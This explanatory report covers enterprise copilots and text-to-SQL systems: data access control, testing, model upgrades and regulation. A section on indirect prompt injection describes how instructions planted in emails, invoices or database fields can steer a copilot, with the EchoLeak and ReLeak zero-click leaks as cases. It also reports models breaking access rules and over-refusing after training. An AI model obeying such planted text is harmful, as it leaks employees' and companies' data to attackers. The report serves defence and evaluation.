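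A copilot that a company builds itself often reaches the database through a single account with very broad access, because that is easier to set up than an account for each employee. The database then applies the same permissions to a warehouse worker as to the finance director. The copilot's own software has to do all the filtering, and a mistake in it can expose data to employees who shouldn't see it.

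Old sharing settings can expose sensitive files even when the copilot follows every permission. Suppose someone at the wholesaler shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company in 2019. This did little harm while hardly anyone knew the folder existed. But a copilot searches by meaning, so a question about pay can bring up the spreadsheet. Because a better model won't fix this, someone has to find the file and change who can open it.

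A summary can also reveal figures the user isn't allowed to see. Suppose a clerk can't see individual salaries but can ask for the total payroll, which was 9,000 euros for three people in October and 12,000 for four in November. If nobody else's pay changed, the new colleague earns 3,000. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) gives another example, in which hourly wages and hours worked reveal a salary even though the salary column is blocked. Refusing totals for small groups protects the salary of someone who is alone in a department, but it wouldn't protect the new colleague in the payroll example unless the minimum were more than three people.

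### Apps that ask for too much

Administrators decide which outside applications get access, often with little information. Longo and colleagues found 8,232 add-ins for Microsoft 365 in Microsoft's marketplace. After combining several sources, they had a description and a list of requested permissions for only 1,069 apps. They also compared three ways of installing the same Wikipedia app, and only one showed any information about permissions.

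The researchers grouped the apps by purpose and looked for permissions that were unusual within each group. Three detection methods agreed on 139 apps, or 13 percent. A holiday planner that could edit every employee's calendar was among the clearest cases. A project management app requested permission to change how everyone in the organisation signs in.

The methods flag anything rare, including rare good practice, so the 13 percent is not the share of dangerous apps. One flagged app had permissions that applied only to the team that had installed it, which is safer than access to everything. Longo and colleagues examined eight flagged apps by hand and write that the unusual permissions looked excessive in six, but their descriptions support this for only four. The study covers third-party apps in general, not Microsoft's Copilot, and it shows what the apps are allowed to do but not what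 they have done. About a fifth of the AI meeting assistants asked for more than ten permissions.

### When the model obeys a document

A language model receives the company's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages as one sequence of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts to obey. If an outsider puts an instruction into an email, an invoice or a database field, the model may follow it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the instruction reaches the model when an employee asks an ordinary question, without the attacker ever using the copilot.

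Unlike an outdated travel policy, which misleads a copilot by accident, hostile text can make it act for an attacker. Access rights don't prevent this, because the copilot works with the employee's rights and the attacker can use them through it. The wholesaler's extraction system is exposed too, because every invoice it reads comes from outside the company.

The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker obtain internal data without any action by the user. The security company Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May, according to Windows Central. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that no customers were affected. Microsoft applied the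 fix on its servers, so customers had nothing to install, SecurityWeek reported.

Similar flaws followed in 2026.

| Flaw | Made public | Unusual action needed from the user | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | None | None |
| CVE-2026-26129 | May 2026 | None | None |
| SearchLeak | June 2026 | A click on a link | None |
| ReLeak, three flaws | December 2026 | None | None |

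Not all of these flaws are known to have involved hostile text in a document. A Microsoft employee found the May flaw, which Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* describes only in general terms. SearchLeak, which depended on a link, could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files, The Next Web reported. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists it as critical and fully fixed. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported another data leak, CoSnitch, which Microsoft had also fixed.

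The ReLeak attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot most resemble EchoLeak. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents the three flaws behind them, which were found by Cato Networks, a security vendor. A malicious email could start a leak without the recipient opening it (Pixel Magazine, *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos*, 2026). Microsoft fixed the flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

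Reports of "no known attacks" come from Microsoft or the people who found the flaws, who may not see every attack. Still, the record suggests that fixing one flaw at a time leaves the underlying weakness in place. The EchoLeak researchers, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, argue that an email from an unprivileged sender should not be able to connect to privileged data at all.

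One way to apply that principle is to separate trusted instructions from retrieved text. The simplest version labels each passage as material to read rather than obey. This probably helps, but the model can ignore the label. A stricter version uses two models. The first reads the supplier's invoice and can only fill in fields such as the date and total. The second has access to company data but never receives the invoice. Hostile text can still falsify a total, but it can't start a search of the company's files. The stricter version is less flexible, because a copilot that summarises free text has to pass free text on.

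Limits on where a copilot can send data add another barrier, but they can also fail. AIAIAI.FYI reports that a documented block on outgoing traffic failed in the ReLeak case.

### Telling the model who may see what

A company could write its access rules into the prompt. Fei and Yang tested this on three text-to-SQL benchmarks with 53 databases. A language model generated roles for each database, such as a sales analyst, and listed the columns and operations each role could use. Four people with database experience reviewed the roles. The tested models received the question, the role and its permissions, and had to refuse if the reference query needed a column or operation the role could not use.

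The table shows some results on the BIRD questions. For about 65 percent of the combinations of role and question, the correct response was to refuse. The first two columns are shares of all combinations, and the last is a share of the permitted combinations.

| Model | Broke the rules | Refused a permitted question | Answered correctly, if permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.7% | 1.8% | 64.7% |
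| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | 8.8% | 1.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 | 10.5% | 0.7% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.2% | 0.9% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, coder version | 49.9% | 0.1% | 55.2% |
| Snowflake-R1-7B | 65.1% | 0.1% | 61.2% |

Snowflake's small model, which specialises in SQL, almost never refused a question, yet it answered permitted questions better than GPT-5 did. Skill at writing SQL is therefore a poor guide to whether a model follows access rules. On the harder LiveSQLBench questions, which include changes to data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rules in 13.3 percent of cases and GPT-5 in 17.8 percent. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

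Hiding the forbidden columns from the model had mixed results. The coder version of DeepSeek broke the rules less often, in 40.1 percent of cases, but GPT-5-mini's violation rate rose from 12.7 to 26.8 percent. In about two thirds of GPT-5-mini's violations, the query used only permitted columns, although the question needed others. For example, if a sales representative who can't see purchase costs asks for the profit on desks, the model might add up desk sales and call the result profit. The representative would get a wrong number, even though the query leaks no restricted data and the database would accept it.

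Training a model to refuse can make it refuse too often. After such training, one small model broke the rules in 5.6 percent of the cases on Spider, down from 50.4 percent, but it also refused more than a third of the questions it should have answered.

### Putting the rules in the database

A database can enforce the same rules without asking the model. Suppose the wholesaler adds a region to each order.

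| order_id | value | region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | north |
| 2 | 50 | south |

In PostgreSQL, a common database system, an administrator can attach a rule to the table. The rule below looks up the regions of the account that sent the query:

```
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_region ON orders FOR SELECT
USING (region IN (SELECT region FROM staff_regions
                  WHERE login = current_user));
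```

When the representative for the north asks for all orders, the database returns only order 1, whatever SQL the model has written. Hostile text in a document may change the query but not the access rule, because the database never processes that text as an instruction. The model may follow a rule in the prompt on one attempt and not on the next, because everything else in the prompt also affects its output.

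The rule works only if the database can identify the employee. With one shared account, `current_user` is the same for everybody. PostgreSQL also exempts superusers and, by default, the table's owner from such rules, so the copilot must not connect as either.

Enforcing access rights can produce an error that the user doesn't notice. If the representative asks for total sales, the same rule makes `SELECT SUM(value) FROM orders` return 100 instead of 150, with no error message. Fei and Yang note that some databases reject a forbidden query while others hide the values without notice. The copilot therefore has to state the scope of its answer, for example "sales in the north".

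### Permission checks in document search

For documents, the equivalent is to remove every passage the employee isn't allowed to open before any text reaches the model. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for RAG systems, reports a test in which row-level rules in the database reduced leaks between customers' data from 0.2 percent to zero over 1,000 queries. If each rate comes from 1,000 queries, the difference is two leaks, which could be chance. A better argument for the method is that a passage that never reaches the model can't appear in the answer.

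Filters that rely on a model's judgement are weaker. *ARBITER* (2025) describes a language model that decides which roles may see which material. The model was right 85 percent of the time on artificial roles, which the paper calls not yet good enough for use. Another filter for confidential material, described in the survey, caught only 74 percent of the relevant cases when users didn't name the project they were asking about.

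Even fixed rules depend on correct labels. If someone labels a salary spreadsheet as a general document, the search will treat it as one. The software also has to update the permissions in its search index when they change in the original files, or a former member of the finance team may still be able to find finance documents.

A test that finds no leaks can also be misleading. *MemArena* (2026) tested whether personal assistants, not business ones, kept an owner's secrets from other people. When they did, it was mostly because they lacked the fact, not because they recognised that they should withhold it. One ordinary keyword search left the record containing the secret out of its top ten results for 76.7 percent of the questions. A company's assistant that passes a leak test with a poor search could fail it after the company improves the search.

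### Keeping a query from doing damage

Access rules control what a query may read, but a permitted query can still overload the database or change the wrong records. The table compares the usual safeguards.

| Safeguard | Prevents | Does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only account | Changing or deleting records | Reading confidential data, slow queries |
| Row-level rules | Reading other people's rows | Mistakes in the rule, conclusions drawn from permitted data |
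| List of allowed tables | Use of payroll or retired tables | Misuse of the tables on the list |
| Limit on time or cost | Overloading the database | Wrong answers, damage within the limit |
| Approval before any change | Changes that the reviewer recognises as wrong | Changes that the reviewer misunderstands |

A query can overload a database by accident. If the model omits the condition that matches items to orders, the database pairs every order with every item line. This gives six rows instead of three in the original example, but 30 billion with 100,000 orders and 300,000 item lines. A limit on the number of rows returned won't help if the query adds them up, because the result is a single row. A limit on running time will stop the query. The software should then report a failure, since a total from part of the data would be another silent error. Running the copilot's queries on a separate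 copy of the database also protects order entry, though the copy's data will be slightly older.

A read-only account is the simplest protection against unwanted changes, provided it also can't run stored functions that write data. But the user needs to be told that nothing has changed. In one of Fei and Yang's examples, the Snowflake model was asked to mark certain audits as overdue. Its reasoning correctly identified this as a change to the data, but the query it wrote only listed the audits, and a user could easily take that list as confirmation that they had been marked.

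If the copilot does need to make changes, a person should approve each one, and the approval screen should show its actual effect. Suppose the manager asks to cancel order 2 and the model writes this:

```
UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'
```

The command has no filter, so it would cancel both orders. A confirmation screen that lists both orders gives the manager a chance to notice the mistake, whereas the question "Cancel order 2?" would hide it by repeating the request. The software must then run exactly the command the manager approved and undo it if it affects any rows that weren't listed.

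## Testing and monitoring a system in use

When a manager asks for last week's sales, there is no reference query to check the answer against, as there is in a benchmark. A company can therefore measure accuracy only on questions it has answered in advance, or on live answers that a person checks afterwards. For all other answers, it has to rely on indirect signs of error.

### FLINT on a financial database

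Sehanobish, Coelho and colleagues (2026) describe a text-to-SQL system called FLINT in *From Benchmarks to Production*. Their employer, Kensho, runs it as part of a financial data service. FLINT's database stores most categories as numeric codes. In the paper's examples, total revenue is item 28 and an annual period is type 1. A query with the wrong code still runs and returns a normal-looking figure.

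FLINT answers a question in six steps:

1. A language model picks the reference tables it needs, reads their rows and chooses the codes. The table of financial metrics has 11,412 entries, so experts cut it to about 2,500, and text matching then leaves 50 to 100 for the model.
2. A search fetches three similar questions from a small bank of examples that experts wrote.
3. A separate service converts company names into company numbers.
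4. The model selects tables, columns and joins.
5. The model writes the SQL.
6. The database runs the query. If it returns an error, the model gets one chance to correct it.

Kensho's researchers tested FLINT on 359 questions from six months of production logs. With Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, it correctly answered 68.8 percent of the questions about company finances and 65.2 percent of those about transactions such as mergers. None of the seven competing methods, which the researchers adapted themselves, reached 50 percent. Without the first step, FLINT's accuracy fell to 54.8 percent on the finance questions and 33.3 percent on the transaction questions.

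All 117 of FLINT's wrong answers came from queries that ran without an error. Of these, 71 had the wrong columns, 30 a wrong filter or calculation and 16 the wrong tables. Some were harmless, such as a correct result with one extra column. Counting those as correct raised accuracy to about 85 and 76 percent, which still leaves between one in seven and one in four answers wrong with no error message. The paper gives no accuracy figure for live traffic.

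### What the live signals miss

Before a FLINT query runs, a gateway rejects it if it uses tables or columns the user isn't allowed to see. A second check blocks commands that change data, joins that multiply rows beyond a set limit, and searches of a whole table without a filter. A strict version of the second check would block the wholesaler's correct query for total sales, because that query has no filter. It would probably allow the join that returns 250, because that join only turns two rows into three.

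Kensho also watches for signs of trouble after a query has run. The examples below apply its signals to errors from earlier sections.

| Signal | Can reveal | Does not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Error or timeout | A query that names a nonexistent column | A wrong query that runs |
| Empty result | A list filtered by "Finished" when the database uses "Completed" | A count with the same filter, which returns one row containing 0 |
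| Unusually large result | A list that a join has multiplied | The sum of that list, which is a single row |
| Unusual share of missing values | A join that finds few matches | A wrong column that is full of values |
| Bad rating or rephrased question | An answer the user found odd | A total of 250 that looks plausible |

A silent choice between order dates and delivery dates triggers none of these signals.

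Kensho also tracks averages, including the share of queries that run, response times and user satisfaction. A query can run and still return the wrong answer. In Kensho's own test, more than 99 percent of queries ran for every method, including one that answered only 16.3 percent of the financial questions correctly.

The wholesaler could add two simple checks. Each night, software could send the system a few questions whose answers are already in the accounts, such as total sales for a closed month. A changed answer would point to a problem in the tables or the system. Each month, someone could also check a random sample of the answers users received. Complaints can't replace this second check because they miss errors that users don't notice.

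### Scoring a test set with BADGER

Comparing results with a known answer is hard because one query may label a column "revenue" and another "total_revenue", or one may round to whole dollars. In *BADGER*, Serrao, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) describe software from their employer, Merkle, that handles such differences in two stages. A language model first matches the columns and sets how much rounding to allow. The software then uses fixed rules to compare the two tables cell by cell.

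Three Merkle data specialists judged 150 answers from systems at two clients, and the researchers compared the specialists' majority verdicts with several automatic scores. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Wrong answers caught, of 58 | Correct answers rejected, of 92 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BADGER, both stages | 54 | 17 | 0.72 |
| Model judge alone | 34 | 1 | 0.62 |
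| BIRD's comparison, adapted | 52 | 42 | 0.40 |

The difference in kappa between the first two rows could be due to chance, but the two methods make different mistakes. The model judge accepted 24 wrong answers, while BADGER accepted four but created more work by rejecting correct ones. In a release test, rejecting a correct answer is usually less harmful than accepting a wrong one, because a person can review the rejected answers.

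By default, BADGER treats two numbers as matching if they differ by at most 1 percent, unless the model recommends another limit. This tolerance can let errors through. On sales of 1,000,000 euros, a query that omits 8,000 euros of refunds would pass.

Other parts of BADGER use fixed rules to check whether a query ran and whether an agent called the right tools in the right order. A model judges the quality of the SQL and the writing, and the answer's faithfulness. An answer counts as faithful if it scores at least 0.8, so up to one in five of its claims can lack support. The comparison with people covered only the scoring of query results. That scoring needs a reference answer, so it can't be used to grade the answer to a new question from the manager.

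### Asking the same question again

A language model may answer the same question differently on another attempt. In *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?*, Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas (2026) ran nine BIRD questions 50 times each with several models. The table shows the results for two older models.

| Share of the 50 runs that were correct | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
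|---|---|---|
| All | 5 questions | 6 questions |
| 90 to 98 percent | 3 questions | None |
| 52 percent | 1 question | None |
| 4 to 12 percent | None | 3 questions |

GPT-4o's answers to its hardest question varied so much between runs that the result of a single run would be right or wrong almost at random. GPT-5.2 varied less, mostly because it kept failing the same three questions. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that a system can be perfectly consistent on a question and wrong every time.

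Average scores hide variation between runs because gains and losses on individual items cancel out. In *ABISS* (2026), a text-to-SQL benchmark, rerunning the same prompts changed no system's score on any dataset by more than 2.4 points. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) reports that average scores stayed within about one percentage point over five runs.

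In document search, much of the variation between runs starts before the model writes its answer. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) compared repeated runs of a company's RAG system and found that they differed mainly because of the plan for what to search for. Only 18 percent of the differing pairs had identical retrieval and differed only in the final text. Repeated answers usually had the same meaning but different wording, so an alarm that compares exact text would go off constantly.

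In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) of IBM ran five models on financial tasks, 16 times per setting, and compared the exact text of the outputs. With randomness switched off, two small models always repeated their RAG answers word for word, while GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, did so only 12.5 percent of the time. SQL was more stable than RAG answers. The researchers recommend small models for regulated work, but their test did not measure correctness, and five models are too few to show that size caused the difference.

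### When the model changes

Providers retire their models, so a company eventually has to switch to a new one. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested two successive upgrades on 900 public test items, running each model 50 times on every item. They called an item reliably better or worse if its share of correct answers moved by at least 20 points and chance could not explain the change.

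| Upgrade | Test | Average score | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

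Every upgrade made the answers to some test items worse, even where the average score rose. Xu and Wu chose tests on which these models were inconsistent, so the answers to a company's own questions may change less.

Running each item once would have been a poor way to detect declines. Across all the comparisons, including the direct move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, single runs showed 175 answers changing from right to wrong. Only 87 of those were reliable declines, and the single runs missed 115 others.

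The last row also shows why the output format needs its own test. The drop of 3.9 points almost disappeared when the scoring ignored small formatting differences. A person might not mind those differences, but accounting software that requires an exact format could reject the record.

After a model update, re-running the whole test set is safer than re-running only the questions that seem at risk. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a signal in small open models that predicts which answers an update will break, and found none that worked best across all tasks and updates.

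A model's behaviour can also change without an announced update. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes at seven providers, based on hourly checks of 189 model services over more than four months. The providers' records were not available to confirm them. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test in which SQL code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed a security check the next. One failure could be ordinary variation, and repeated runs on both days would have helped to distinguish that from a change in the model.

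A model that grades answers can change as well. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), switching the grading model from Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5 turned 4.8 percent of verdicts from right to wrong with one prompt and 11.5 percent with another. A company should therefore avoid replacing the tested model and the grading model at the same time.

### A release test

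A release test decides whether a new version may replace the current one. The wholesaler's could work like this:

1. Staff collect about 200 real questions, the number that an earlier section found sufficient for a general picture, and check the reference answers. They keep the set out of prompts and training examples.
2. The current and the new version each answer every question five times, using the same copy of the database and documents.
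3. Staff compare the versions question by question. An increase from 170 to 174 correct answers could mean 14 repairs and 10 new errors, and those 10 might include the monthly sales total.
4. Separate tests cover output format, unanswerable questions, access rights and response time.
5. The company keeps the old version available in case the new one fails in use.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends repeating such tests when the model, the prompt, the ranking of search results or a large part of the documents changes. Changes to the database tables should also prompt a retest. The frozen copy of the database can't show their effect, so the company also has to run the reference queries and the system on the new tables. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) notes that even a small change to a prompt can break answers while the average hardly changes.

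For document extraction, *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026) suggests re-checking a sample of old documents with the new model and recording which model produced each entry. If a fault appears later, the company knows which documents to check again.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku, the retiring model in its question-answering product, which handles 5.3 million chats a month. The team first removed candidates that could not keep to the required output format. It then compared the rest with Claude 3 Haiku on correctness, the share of "I don't know" answers, speed and style.

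An automatic judge scored answers for correctness, after people had graded a sample to measure its mistakes. On Verint's own questions, the judge accepted an estimated 90.5 percent of correct answers and 37.5 percent of wrong ones. Casey and colleagues included the uncertainty from these mistakes when they compared models. Qwen3-32B, which they chose as the main replacement, was an estimated 9.8 points more accurate than the old model, with a 90 percent interval of about 4 to 16 points. Another candidate, Amazon's Nova Micro, was about 9 points less accurate. Rewriting the prompt for a new model did not clearly improve results across both test sets.

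### Wrong queries on large data

A wrong query costs money even if someone notices the mistake, because the company pays to run it and then pays again for the next attempt. Eizaguirre and colleagues calculate the expected cost of a valid answer:

cost per valid answer = cost of one attempt / share of attempts that are valid

If an attempt costs $0.06 and 60 percent of attempts are valid, a valid answer costs $0.10 on average. The researchers tested this on TPC-H, a standard set of business questions with data of adjustable size. On the one simple question in the table, GPT-5.2 was correct in six of ten attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in all ten.

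| Approximate data size | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabytes | $0.10 | $0.12 |
| 100 gigabytes | $0.19 | $0.17 |
| 1 terabyte | $0.94 | $0.62 |

With 10 gigabytes of data, GPT-5.2 is cheaper despite its errors, because the model costs much less to use. With a terabyte, running the query accounts for most of the cost with either model, so failed attempts become expensive. Queries also take longer on more data, and another query took 13.3 times as long on a terabyte as on 10 gigabytes.

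The formula holds only if someone recognises each wrong result and tries again. If an error goes unnoticed, nobody tries again, so the database bill is lower, but the company may act on the wrong number.

### Choosing an error target from costs

Lonkar's rule for deciding whether to review a single value can also set an error target for a whole system. Reviewing every case pays once the error rate rises above:

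price of a review / (share of errors caught × loss from an error)

Suppose a review costs 1 euro and catches 80 percent of errors. If an error costs 50 euros, review saves money when the error rate is above 1 / (0.8 × 50), or 2.5 percent. If an error costs 400 euros, the threshold falls to 0.31 percent.

Suppose the wholesaler processes 1,000 invoices a month and 20 have a wrong total. Of those 20, 15 are among the 300 invoices with the lowest confidence scores. The table shows the cost of review plus the expected loss from the remaining errors.

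| Policy | Error costs €50 | Error costs €400 |
|---|---|---|
| No review | €1,000 | €8,000 |
| Review the 300 lowest-scoring invoices | €700 | €3,500 |
| Review all invoices | €1,200 | €2,600 |

Reviewing only the invoices with low confidence scores saves money when errors are cheap. If errors are expensive, it is better to review every invoice, because the five errors among the high-scoring invoices cost more than the 700 extra reviews.

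A strict target is also hard to verify. To show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 0.31 percent, the company would need to check about 960 randomly chosen invoices and find no errors. For payments of this kind, an automatic comparison with the original order may be more practical than trying to prove that nobody needs to check them.

The loss is the most uncertain number in this calculation. The wholesaler may recover a duplicate payment with a phone call, while a wrong sales figure in a loan application could cost far more than the average error. The wholesaler should set separate targets for such cases.

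### When organisations acted on wrong answers

In the Air Canada case, an employee admitted to the customer that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The tribunal still held Air Canada liable because the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. Routine tests of the chatbot's answers against the airline's fare rules might have found the error before a customer relied on it.

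In 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee of about 440,000 Australian dollars for a government report that cited nonexistent works and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a tool based on GPT-4o, but it did not say that the tool had caused the errors. Looking up each reference would have exposed them, just as searching for the match would have exposed the error in the West Midlands Police report.

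None of these cases involved a faulty database query or a misread invoice. Companies can often correct such errors internally, so it is hard to judge from public cases how common they are.

### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for business software according to what the software is for. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, evaluating employees, judging a person's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding who receives public benefits. Adding up sales, reading supplier invoices and explaining a travel policy are not on the list, but the wholesaler's copilot could become a high-risk system if managers used it to rank job applicants.

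The Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task from its high-risk rules, and its preamble gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. Simple document extraction can therefore fall outside those rules even in an area the Act lists as high-risk, unless the system profiles people.

The provider of a high-risk system has to test its accuracy, build in logging and human oversight, and monitor it after release. The company using the system has to assign competent people to oversee it, follow the provider's instructions, watch for problems and keep logs for at least six months. An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

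Banks also have guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from wrong or misused models. Since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied such guidance to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. It expects these banks to list all their models, rate the risk of each, have independent staff validate them and keep monitoring them.

Khatchadourian and Franco also cite international and US guidance that decisions should be consistent and traceable, with proper records of AI outcomes. They interpret consistency as identical text, which is stricter than the passages they quote. Their record-keeping method is more widely useful. The software stores the prompt, response, model settings and document version for each answer, so an auditor can reconstruct it months later, even if the documents have since changed.
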